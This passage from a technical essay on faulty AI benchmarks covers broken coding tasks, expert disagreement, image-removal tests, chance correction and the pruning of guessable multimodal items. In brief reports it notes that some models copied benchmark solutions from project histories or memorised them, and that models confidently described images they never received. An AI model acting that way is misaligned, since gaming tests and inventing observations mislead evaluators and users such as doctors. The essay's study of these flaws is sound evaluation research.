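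The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the full number may be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. If all 82 were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and a separate probe showed that leading models had memorised some of the solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

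SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but its builders also took them from the histories of existing projects. In eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark after an audit of those tasks, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task in a working copy of the project, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

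Unlike the February figure, this estimate covers the whole benchmark. It may be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose overly lenient tests as the problem, and an incomplete solution can pass such tests. If every broken task had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%, yet the best reached 80.3%. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

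OpenAI traces the faults to the source material. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks specifically for testing models. That would cost more than collecting tasks automatically, but automatically collected tasks needed extensive checking in two successive benchmarks.

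### When experts really disagree

Competent experts still disagree on some items after careful adjudication, and the right response depends on why they disagree. Often the question omits a necessary detail. For example, two lawyers may disagree about whether an employer can dismiss someone without notice because they have different countries in mind. Adding the country and the date to the question may resolve the disagreement.

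Some questions have more than one good answer. If a question asks what to do after an unclear X-ray, one radiologist may suggest repeating it and another may suggest a CT scan. The answer key should accept both if each expert considers the other's answer reasonable. In a multiple-choice question, it is better to rewrite the options so that only one is right, because accepting two out of four gives a random guess a 50% chance of being marked correct.

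Cases are harder when the experts reject each other's answers and no further evidence is available. Using the majority vote as the answer key would hide the fact that nobody knows the answer. Leaving such items out of the main score and reporting how often the model agrees with the experts, alongside how often the experts agree with one another, is more informative. If ten radiologists look at a faint shadow, and six call it an infection while four call it normal, two of them picked at random will agree 47% of the time. A model that answers "infection" agrees with 60% of them, the highest rate any single answer could achieve. If the model may reply at length, the best response might be to explain the uncertainty, but marking that requires a rubric, a list of criteria for free-form answers.

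A team should drop an item if only its author can verify the answer, or if repairing it would change what it tests. But dropping every disputed item leaves a test with less uncertainty than the work itself, and the effect varies by field. Among the HLE items that didn't pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues found that more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could neither confirm nor refute roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. Part of this difference arose because the experts who checked the items came mainly from mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computing. A team without the right specialists should record such items as unchecked, and label items "disputed" only when qualified people have checked them and disagreed.

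## Testing whether the questions need the image

Even an item with a sound answer key may be answerable without its image. Evaluators check for this with modality ablation, rerunning a test with one kind of input, such as the image, removed or replaced. The basic measurement is blind accuracy, a model's accuracy when it gets only the text of the items. The gain from vision is the accuracy with the image minus the blind accuracy. If the model that scored 74% on the illustrative X-ray items scores 50% blind, its gain from vision is 24 percentage points.

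### What each test isolates

Removing the image is the simplest ablation. Other versions help to find out where the answer is coming from.

| What the evaluator changes | What the model still has | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the image | Question and options | The text is enough |
| Replaces the image with a blank or noise | The same, plus a meaningless image | The text is enough, or the odd image has triggered a lucky default answer |
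| Swaps in another item's image | The same, plus a normal but irrelevant image | The text is enough even when there is a picture to look at |
| Swaps in an image with a different right answer, and marks by that answer | A complete new item | The model follows the image |
| Hides the part of the image that shows the answer | The rest of the item | The model is using something else |
| Removes or swaps the question | Image and options | The image alone points to the right option |
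| Removes image and question | Options | The wording of the options gives the answer away |
| Removes image and options | Question | Common knowledge supplies the answer |

Apart from the missing input, every run should use the same instructions and settings, or the comparison will mix up the effect of the image with the effect of the prompt.

The answer options often let a model answer an item without the image. In an MMMU item that Yue and colleagues reproduce, the image shows five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, and each option labels the stages in a different order. A text-only model replied that it could not see the image and picked the standard order from biology. The question alone can also be enough. *ZoomGain* (2026) asked two small models, without the image or options, what type of jewellery a person was wearing on a finger, and both answered "ring".

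Even questions written by experts can be answerable without the image. For *MicroVQA*, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had 12 biologists spend 30 to 40 minutes writing each question and answer. When a language model turned a first draft of these into multiple-choice items, GPT-4o got 93% right without the images. General knowledge of biology was enough to rule out many of the wrong options, and others were vaguer than the right one.

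Changing the answer options can show how a model succeeds without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models for Microsoft Research. They selected 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without it, against a chance level of 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. This made the test easier when the image was included, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, its score fell to 20%, so its earlier success had depended on the original wrong options. GPT-5 may have seen those sets of options in training, or learned which diagnosis is usually correct when it appears with certain others.

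Gu and colleagues' test of shuffling the answer options is less convincing. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's blind accuracy by 5.7 points, which they interpret as reliance on the position of the answer. But it also raised the model's accuracy with the image by 4.6 points, which they think may be random variation. On 175 items, these changes amount to ten and eight answers. The other leading models' blind scores also fell, so the effect may be real, but a single shuffle isn't enough to establish its size.

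### What models do when nobody mentions the missing image

*MIRAGE* measured how often models notice that an image is missing by giving them 200 questions about images as plain text, without the images. The questions cover 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates. GPT-5 acted as the judge model (a language model that marks other models' answers) and checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of a model's replies did neither. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluations often do, raised the share of such replies to between 90% and 100% for most models. Because the judge checked only for a mention of the missing image or uncertainty, this share also includes short, confident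 answers that don't describe an image.

These figures come from tests through the companies' APIs. In the companies' ordinary chat products, the models noticed the missing image more often, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment undid this improvement. If a program fails to pass on an image but still tells the model that one is attached, the model could therefore write a confident report on an image it never received.

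The same researchers ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. The instructions for five of the six benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer. The scores therefore measure how well a model can answer from the text alone, and give little evidence of whether it would have asked for the image if allowed.

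The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in one of them. *MIRAGE* suggests that a model that assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knows it is guessing. The guessing prompt, which first referred to an image and then withdrew it, may instead have led to less careful work. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who only asks for guesses may underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone. It is safer to test with and without the guessing prompt and report the higher score.

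*MIRAGE* trained a text-only model on questions from *ReXVQA* (2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 100,000 of the public training questions without their images. On a held-out set, it beat every leading vision-language model tested, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this, because the original model came out about nine months before the benchmark. A more likely explanation is that the training and test questions share patterns in their wording and in which answers tend to be right, as in the video experiment by Brown and colleagues.

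The comparison with radiologists needs care because the best human reader that *ReXVQA* mentions, who scored 77.3%, was a resident, a doctor still training in the specialty. Also, none of the readers had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The experiment is strong evidence that the questions are predictable, but it is not evidence that a text-only model knows more radiology than a radiologist.

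### Correcting the headline ratio for chance

The claim that models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the image is based on raw scores, which include correct guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with the image, and the text alone gives no clue to the answer. Without the image, the model would still score 25% on four-option items by guessing, which is 31% of its original accuracy. On yes/no items it would score 50%, which is 63% of its original accuracy.

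Comparing chance-corrected accuracies avoids this. On items with m options the chance level is 1/m, so a model with blind accuracy b and accuracy s with the image keeps a corrected share of

(b − 1/m) / (s − 1/m)

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its raw accuracy when the images were removed. *MIRAGE* describes the items as having five options. Correcting for guessing among five options lowers the two scores to 30% and 52%, and the share kept to 57%. However, Burgess and colleagues give 22.0% as the score for random guessing, so some items must have fewer than five options. Correcting with 22% instead of 20% lowers the share to 55%.

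The table applies the same correction to the other models for which *MIRAGE* gives counts. It also includes MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions. *OctoMed* (2025), a study of how to train medical models, confirms that each question has five options.

| Benchmark and model | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with image | Share kept, raw | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
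| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Without the image, two of the three models still keep more than half of their corrected accuracy, so the finding holds in a weaker form. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which gains 36.7 points from vision on MicroVQA, more than its blind accuracy. *MIRAGE* states that blind accuracy exceeded the gain for every model and benchmark tested, but its counts contradict this on both benchmarks in the table. Part of the difference between models may come from refusals, which count as wrong answers.

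Evaluators have to check the option count for the version of the benchmark that was run. MMMU-Pro comes with four options or with up to ten, and GPT-5.1's corrected share on it is 45% or 56% depending on which chance level applies. The correction is larger for yes/no questions. For example, a model that scored 60% without the image and 80% with it would keep 75% of its raw accuracy but only a third after correction. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks behind the headline figure, consisted entirely of yes/no questions.

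The formula assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On the 175 NEJM questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, far below chance, because it usually declined to answer. Correcting that score would make it negative, even though declining was arguably the best response, so evaluators should report refusals separately. GPT-5 did answer without the images. It kept 57% of its with-image score before the correction and 38% after it.

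### Swapping the scan instead of removing it

Removing the image can also mislead because models have default answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes/no questions, mostly about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. In one test, the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Google's Gemma 4 usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When it did answer a question about a finding, it always answered "No", and so did the two other vision-language models that normally used the image. Their accuracy was therefore the share of answered questions for which "No" was correct. That share depended on how the researchers had built the question set, and it did not measure how well the models read X-rays.

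The mix of answers also affects ordinary scores. A text-only medical model scored 55.3% on the whole set, higher than two of the vision-language models did. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it answered "Yes" to almost every question, and a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It averages the accuracy on cases with the finding and the accuracy on cases without it, so any constant answer scores 50%. On the questions that depend on the X-ray, the text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemma 4, the best of the vision-language models, scored 63.4%. For yes/no items with an uneven mix of answers, balanced accuracy is a better basis for comparison than subtracting a flat 50%.

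In the study's main test, the model always sees an X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each question's X-ray with another patient's, once with the same right answer and once with the opposite one. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would never change its answer in the first case and always change it in the second. Gemma 4 changed 22% of its correct answers when the right answer stayed the same and 54% when it was reversed. Mistral Small 4 changed 14% and 15%, so its answers varied with the image but didn't follow the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "Yes" whatever the X-ray showed.

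Even when a model's answer changes with the finding, the model may be relying on something that accompanies it. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung often has a chest drain, and swapping the image usually changes both. To test for this, the researchers covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma 4 changed 30% of its correct answers, compared with 3% when a patch of the same size covered a far corner and 10% when it covered a comparable area, usually on the other side of the chest.

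The model may still have needed the evidence for the other 70%. Two radiologists also read covered X-rays, and changed only 38% and 13% of their own correct answers. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, and one of the radiologists considered only half of the 100 boxes accurate. Without the human comparison, the model's result would have looked much worse than it was. Gemma 4's confidence didn't help distinguish the two kinds of answer, averaging 98% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and nearly 100% for those that didn't.

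The radiologists also took two ordinary tests. In the first, the finding was present in all 80 cases. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time, while the majority answer of three radiologists scored 76%. In the second, the finding was absent from half of the 200 cases. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. A claim that a model outperforms doctors needs testing on cases both with and without the finding.

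Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to brittle associations between images and answers. Yet 51.7% is well above the 20% chance level, so GPT-5 often followed the new image. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

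### Videos, frames and negative gains

Video needs the same tests, plus one for time. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, use two measures on benchmarks of traffic accidents:

Blind Gap = blind accuracy − chance level

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − blind accuracy

Visual Gain is the gain from vision under another name. The table shows averages for four open models.

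| Benchmark | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3% | 48.6% | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9% | 62.6% | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0% | 33.1% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| TrafficQA | 30.9% | 42.7% | 5.9 | 11.8 |

The models did better on MM-AU without the video. One model's accuracy fell further as the number of frames rose from 8 to 64 and then to 256. The text contains strong cues, including one answer phrase that is correct 234 times. Doing worse with the video is also a sign of weak models, because a competent viewer should not do worse after seeing the accident.

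The two measures are most useful together. VRU-Accident has a large Blind Gap and the largest Visual Gain, so its text reveals a lot about the answers, but the video still adds information. AccidentBench is low on both measures, which could mean that the video is of little use or that the models can't understand it. Testing people with and without the video would show which explanation is right.

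A single frame is a useful intermediate test because it shows the scene but no movement. In *Video-Index* (2026), accuracy on the widely used Video-MME benchmark was 56.7% blind, 56.7% with one frame and 70.2% with 32 frames, so only the longer sequence helped. On Q-Bench-Video, the figures were 48.1%, 63.2% and 72.6%, so one frame supplied more than half of the gain. A benchmark with results like those for Q-Bench-Video partly tests the understanding of still images. The blind prompt in *Video-Index* told the model to guess without seeing the video, so if GPT-5.1's behaviour in *MIRAGE* is typical, the true blind figures may be higher.

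### Items that the image answers by itself

Benchmark builders who try to eliminate text shortcuts can end up with items that models can answer from the image and options alone, without the question. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) replaced each question in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks with one from another item, keeping the original image and options. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, models given the wrong question still beat the random baseline by 41 points. If a picture shows two animals living in partnership and only one option mentions symbiosis, a model can choose that option without knowing the original question.

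The reverse test kept the right question but paired it with a random image. The models beat the baseline by 35 points on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and by 26 on GQA, which uses everyday photographs. Only four of the 23 benchmarks consistently needed both image and question. Two of these, POPE and MME, ask yes/no questions with opposite answers about the same image, so neither the image nor the question is useful alone.

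Madaan and colleagues prefer swapping to blanking because models may react unpredictably to a blank image or an empty question, which is unlike anything in normal use. The cat photographs support their concern, although a random image from the same benchmark can also confuse a model. Their baseline swaps both the image and the question, so it is effectively an options-only test. If the options gave away the answers, the baseline would rise and the other two tests would look better than they should.

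If the aim is to test recognition, answering correctly from the image without the question is a less serious fault than answering correctly from the question without the image, since the model must still recognise what is in the picture. Image-only success matters more when the question asks for one detail among many. A model that names the most obvious abnormality on every X-ray could do well on items that can be answered from the image alone, but be useless to a doctor who asks about the position of a tube.

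An average score can also hide the problem. On COCO, one of the four benchmarks that passed, answering from the text alone was barely better than chance overall but worked well on questions about objects' relative positions. Evaluators should run the tests separately for each type of question.

### When blind success is a fault

In medicine, a model that answers from the text may be doing what a good doctor does, because the patient's age, symptoms and history are evidence. A radiologist who ignored the referral note would make more mistakes. Some questions about an image, such as which treatment to give, depend mainly on medical knowledge. *MIRAGE* does not claim that models never use images.

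A model's accuracy without the images doesn't show whether it reasoned soundly from the text or relied on a giveaway. On the full set of NEJM questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% without the images. On similar questions from the medical journal JAMA, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. JAMA's case descriptions may contain enough information for a competent diagnosis. Alternatively, the options may be easy to eliminate, or the model may have learned the published answers in training.

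The cause determines what needs fixing. If the same text would be available in real work, and the score is meant to cover the whole case, nothing is wrong with the item or the model. The evaluator only has to publish the blind accuracy beside the full score and avoid calling the result a measure of image reading.

An item is faulty if its cue exists only because someone wrote a test, such as a finding that is always present or wrong options that no expert would consider. It is also faulty if the benchmark is meant to test perception and the text reveals the answer, even if the inference is medically sound. Test writers can avoid these faults. The open models that Singla and colleagues tested scored below 10% without the image, however the questions were worded.

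The model is at fault when it follows text that a clear image contradicts, or when it invents a finding although it could have said that the image was missing. It is not at fault for choosing an option when instructed to choose one.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that blind answers come from two different processes. A model may work from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They measured how much the text helps with the Prior Harnessing Index:

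log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means that the question's wording makes the correct answer more probable, and a negative value means that it makes it less probable. For one small open model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro (a factor of about 3.3 if the logarithms are natural) and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Yet the model often gave similar answers to VQA-RAD questions with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign of imagined images.

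They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect. They counted a reply as effectively image-free if it closely matched the blind reply, but a model can also use the image and still give the same answer because its first guess was right. The distinction matters little for scoring a benchmark, because an imagined image can raise accuracy above chance only if something in the text or the model's training points towards the right answer, and blind accuracy includes that contribution in either case. It matters more to developers, because better-written questions may not stop a model from inventing images.

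The earlier illustrative test for collapsed lungs, in which the model found 190 of 200 cases and raised 40 false alarms on the other 800 scans, shows how an evaluator might separate these causes. Suppose that with only the referral notes, the model flags 120 of the 200 and 160 of the other 800. Its blind accuracy is 76%, which is worse than the 80% it would get by always answering "no", but its balanced accuracy is 70%, so the notes contain useful information. Adding the scans raises its balanced accuracy by 25 points, to 95%.

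If real referral notes contain the same information, the blind result is no reason to discard the items. The evaluator can take the 190 cases the model found, keep each note, and replace the scan with one from a patient of similar age and build who doesn't have a collapsed lung. At its usual false-alarm rate of 5%, the model should report a collapse in about 10 of these cases. If it reports a collapse in 57 of them, it is relying on the note over the scan.

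## Removing shortcuts from a multimodal benchmark

Blind accuracy measures only how well a model can already answer the questions without the images. Training on similar items could teach it new shortcuts, so a benchmark can seem free of shortcuts until developers start training for it. Builders also need to find the patterns a model could learn this way. They can then delete the affected items, rewrite them, or pair each question with a second image that reverses the answer.

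### Training a text-only model on the test items

Brown and colleagues recommend that builders train a model on their own test set before releasing it. Their Test-set Stress-Test has four steps:

1. Divide the items at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of the folds.
3. Run it on the fifth fold and record the probability it gives to each correct option. If the answer is a number, record how close the model gets.
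4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been left out once.

Every item now has a guessability score from a model that never trained on its answer. The average of these scores, minus the same model's average before training, measures how much the model learned from the test set. The procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor using Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on the 5,130 items of VSI-Bench, whose questions cover distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms.

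| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (general items chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains build their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. To find such cues, Brown and colleagues trained a simpler program on features like the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can answer questions about their size without the video. Ceiling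 lights are much harder to guess because they average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

The stress test doesn't replace an ordinary blind run. Qwen2-7B learned nothing useful from MMMU's items, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the image, presumably from general knowledge. Blind scores before training were similar on MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items (24.2 and 25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The size of a gain is approximate. On CV-Bench it ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure or changed the folds.

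A developer can learn the same patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained an open video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 items made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms. The training helped almost as much without the video as with it, so the gain from vision grew by only 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4.

### Pruning the guessable items

Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning deletes a batch of the most guessable items, repeats the stress test on the rest, and continues until it has deleted a set number of items or no remaining item scores above a threshold. It repeats the test because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining items. For example, if a builder deletes most of the counting items with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess.

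Pruning also needs a control, because any deletion changes the scores. Brown and colleagues compared each pruning method with random deletion of the same number of items, using the version of LLaVA-Video-7B trained on the 10,000 items.

| How they chose the deleted VSI-Bench items | Share deleted | Gain from vision |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning across question types | 19.5% | 12.4 |
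| Automatic pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written rules for each question type | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand-written rules worked best. They cut the model's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with the video from 57.1 to 48.7. But of seven models tested, only the two with the highest blind scores gained more than about two points from vision. The rules also deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and 2% of the easy ones, so the pruned benchmark tests a different mix of skills. For this reason, Brown and colleagues release it as a separate benchmark. They haven't repeated the stress test on it.

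The choice of diagnostic also affects which items are deleted. The language model selected 200 VSI-Bench items for deletion and the simpler program selected 1,000, but only 68 items were in both sets. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. On MMMU, where the stress test had found almost nothing to learn, deleting 100 items had no more effect than random deletion.

### Filtering with the models under test

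For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues used a simpler filter, dropping items that text-only models could answer, but it worked only against the models of its time. *MIRAGE* tested three newer models without images on the four-option version, where chance is 25%. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the 1,730 items correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. These scores may reflect the newer models' broader knowledge or training on the published items. Smaller models still do badly. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on health questions without images, and they scored 41% and 48% on MMMU but only 19% and 21% on MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro's extra options may partly explain the difference.

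*MIRAGE* proposes filtering the benchmark again each time models are compared. Its method, B-Clean, first runs all the models without images and deletes every item that at least one of them answers correctly. It then tests the models with images on the remaining items. An optional step also deletes items that a specially trained text-only model can answer. Without that step, B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark.

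| Benchmark | Items before and after | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Many of the deleted items may have been sound. Suppose that the text of a five-option item contains no clue at all, and three models guess independently. The item survives only if all three guess wrong, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. B-Clean would therefore delete 49% of perfectly sound items. With k models and m options, the share it deletes is

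1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

This comes to 58% for three models and four options, and 89% for ten models and five options. Comparing more models leaves fewer questions in the benchmark.

The removal rates are higher than guessing alone would produce, so the text did help the models. On MicroVQA, however, much of this help was probably weak. If a cue gave the answer away completely, all three models would tend to succeed on the same items, but the 240 items that survived are close to the 219 expected if their successes were unrelated. The text probably often let a model rule out an option or two and then guess among the rest. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks.

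The cleaned scores are also biased downwards. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images, although random guessing would score 22% on the full benchmark. B-Clean had deleted every question that GPT-5.1 guessed correctly from the text, so if an image doesn't help and the model falls back on the same guess, it is certain to be wrong. A fourth model that took no part in the filtering would have an unfair advantage because its lucky guesses would still count. *MIRAGE* therefore warns against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models.

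GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. The new margins are about ten items on one and five on the other, which may be just noise.

A stricter rule for deletion would save many sound items. An evaluator could run each model five times without images, shuffle the options each time, and delete an item only if some model gets it right at least four times. If three models guessed at random each time, this rule would delete only 2% of sound five-option items. The true figure would be higher, because a model that finds no clue to the answer may still prefer the same option's wording every time. It also helps to filter with models that aren't part of the comparison.

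### When blind accuracy falls below chance

Wang and colleagues combined 7,706 items from six sets of medical questions and tested 13 configurations of open models on them. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full item, 54.0% with the question and options, 43.8% with the image and options, and 29.7% with the options alone. Random guessing would score 22.1%.

They then built a benchmark, also called MedQA-MM, from three of the six sets. They scored items for difficulty and dependence on the image, repaired or removed those with shortcuts, and kept 1,000 of the 4,432 candidates.

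| Input | Accuracy on the 1,000 items |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 26.59% |
| Image and options | 28.47% |
| Question and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |

The text-only accuracy of 5.21% is too low to prove that the shortcuts have gone. Chance level in the three source sets is between 20% and 26%, so a model that learned nothing from the text and guessed should score at least 20%. Unreadable answers, which count as wrong, are unlikely to explain the difference, since they made up only 2% of responses in the wider study.

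One explanation is that the filter overfitted to the models used for filtering. If a builder deletes every item that a model answers correctly without the image, the model will score zero on the remaining items when it repeats its answers. Similar models will score between zero and chance. Wang and colleagues' account of the filtering doesn't name the models used, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the models tested.

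Alternatively, the text may point to a wrong answer that only the image can correct. Such items can be excellent tests of image reading. As some evidence of this, GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, classified 32 of 300 wrong answers as cases where the question text had overridden decisive evidence in the image. Medical experts agreed with its judgement in 92 of the 100 cases they reviewed.

A blind run with an unrelated new model would help decide between the explanations. If it scored about 20%, the earlier result was probably due to fitting. If it also scored about 5%, the text is probably misleading. If it scored 40%, the filter missed some shortcuts. Until someone runs that test, fitting seems more likely to be the main cause, and the 5.21% score is weak evidence of how future models will perform.

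The accuracy of 26.59% with the full item is also hard to interpret. When experts classified 70 errors by their main cause, 29 came from faults in the item or its data, 21 from reasoning and 15 from misreading the image. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues don't generalise from it to the whole benchmark. But the result fits the pattern in Humanity's Last Exam, where selecting items that models fail also selected items with wrong answer keys.

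### Estimating how much an item needs both inputs

Deleting an item because of one correct guess is crude. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers instead. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

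Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, divide ability and difficulty into parts. Their models answer every item in four forms: with the image and text, with either one alone, and with neither. Ability becomes

θ = θ(base) + I × θ(image) + T × θ(text) + I × T × θ(cross)

where I is 1 if the image is present and 0 if it isn't, and T does the same for the text. Difficulty has the same four parts, except that each available input lowers it. The last part applies only when both inputs are present, so it estimates how much an item benefits from the combination beyond what each input contributes alone. Items with a high value are the ones to keep. The full method, M3IRT, treats the parts as separate dimensions, and a simpler variant, M2IRT, adds them up as above.

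To test the methods, Uebayashi and colleagues took three benchmarks and added an equal number of items spoiled by swapping their images or text. Up to 24 models then answered each mixture. In the half of the MMMU mixture that the methods selected, 24% of items were spoiled, compared with about 50% in a random selection. M2IRT needed only 3% of the mixture to rank the models much as the original benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.9).

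The ranking result shows that the method saves effort, but not that it removes shortcuts, because shortcuts also affect the original benchmark's ranking. Mismatched images are also easier to detect than a subtle cue in the options. Nine crowd workers answered 200 items from each benchmark with both inputs and with each alone. Their gain from having both inputs correlated with the method's estimates at 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The workers scored only 41% on MMMU and 23% on MathVista, so they were a poor standard for difficult material.

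M3IRT is a reasonable way to find suspicious items if an evaluator has results from dozens of models. However, its formula doesn't set a minimum probability of success to account for guessing, so it can predict that a weak model has almost no chance on an item that a random guesser would get right a quarter of the time.

### Rewriting the options or adding questions

Rewriting removes the cue without discarding the item. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the options of selected items without changing the correct answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

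| Cue removed | Items | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.6 points |
| The wording of a place, direction, source or similar detail marks out the correct option | 101 | −4.8 points |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.5 points |

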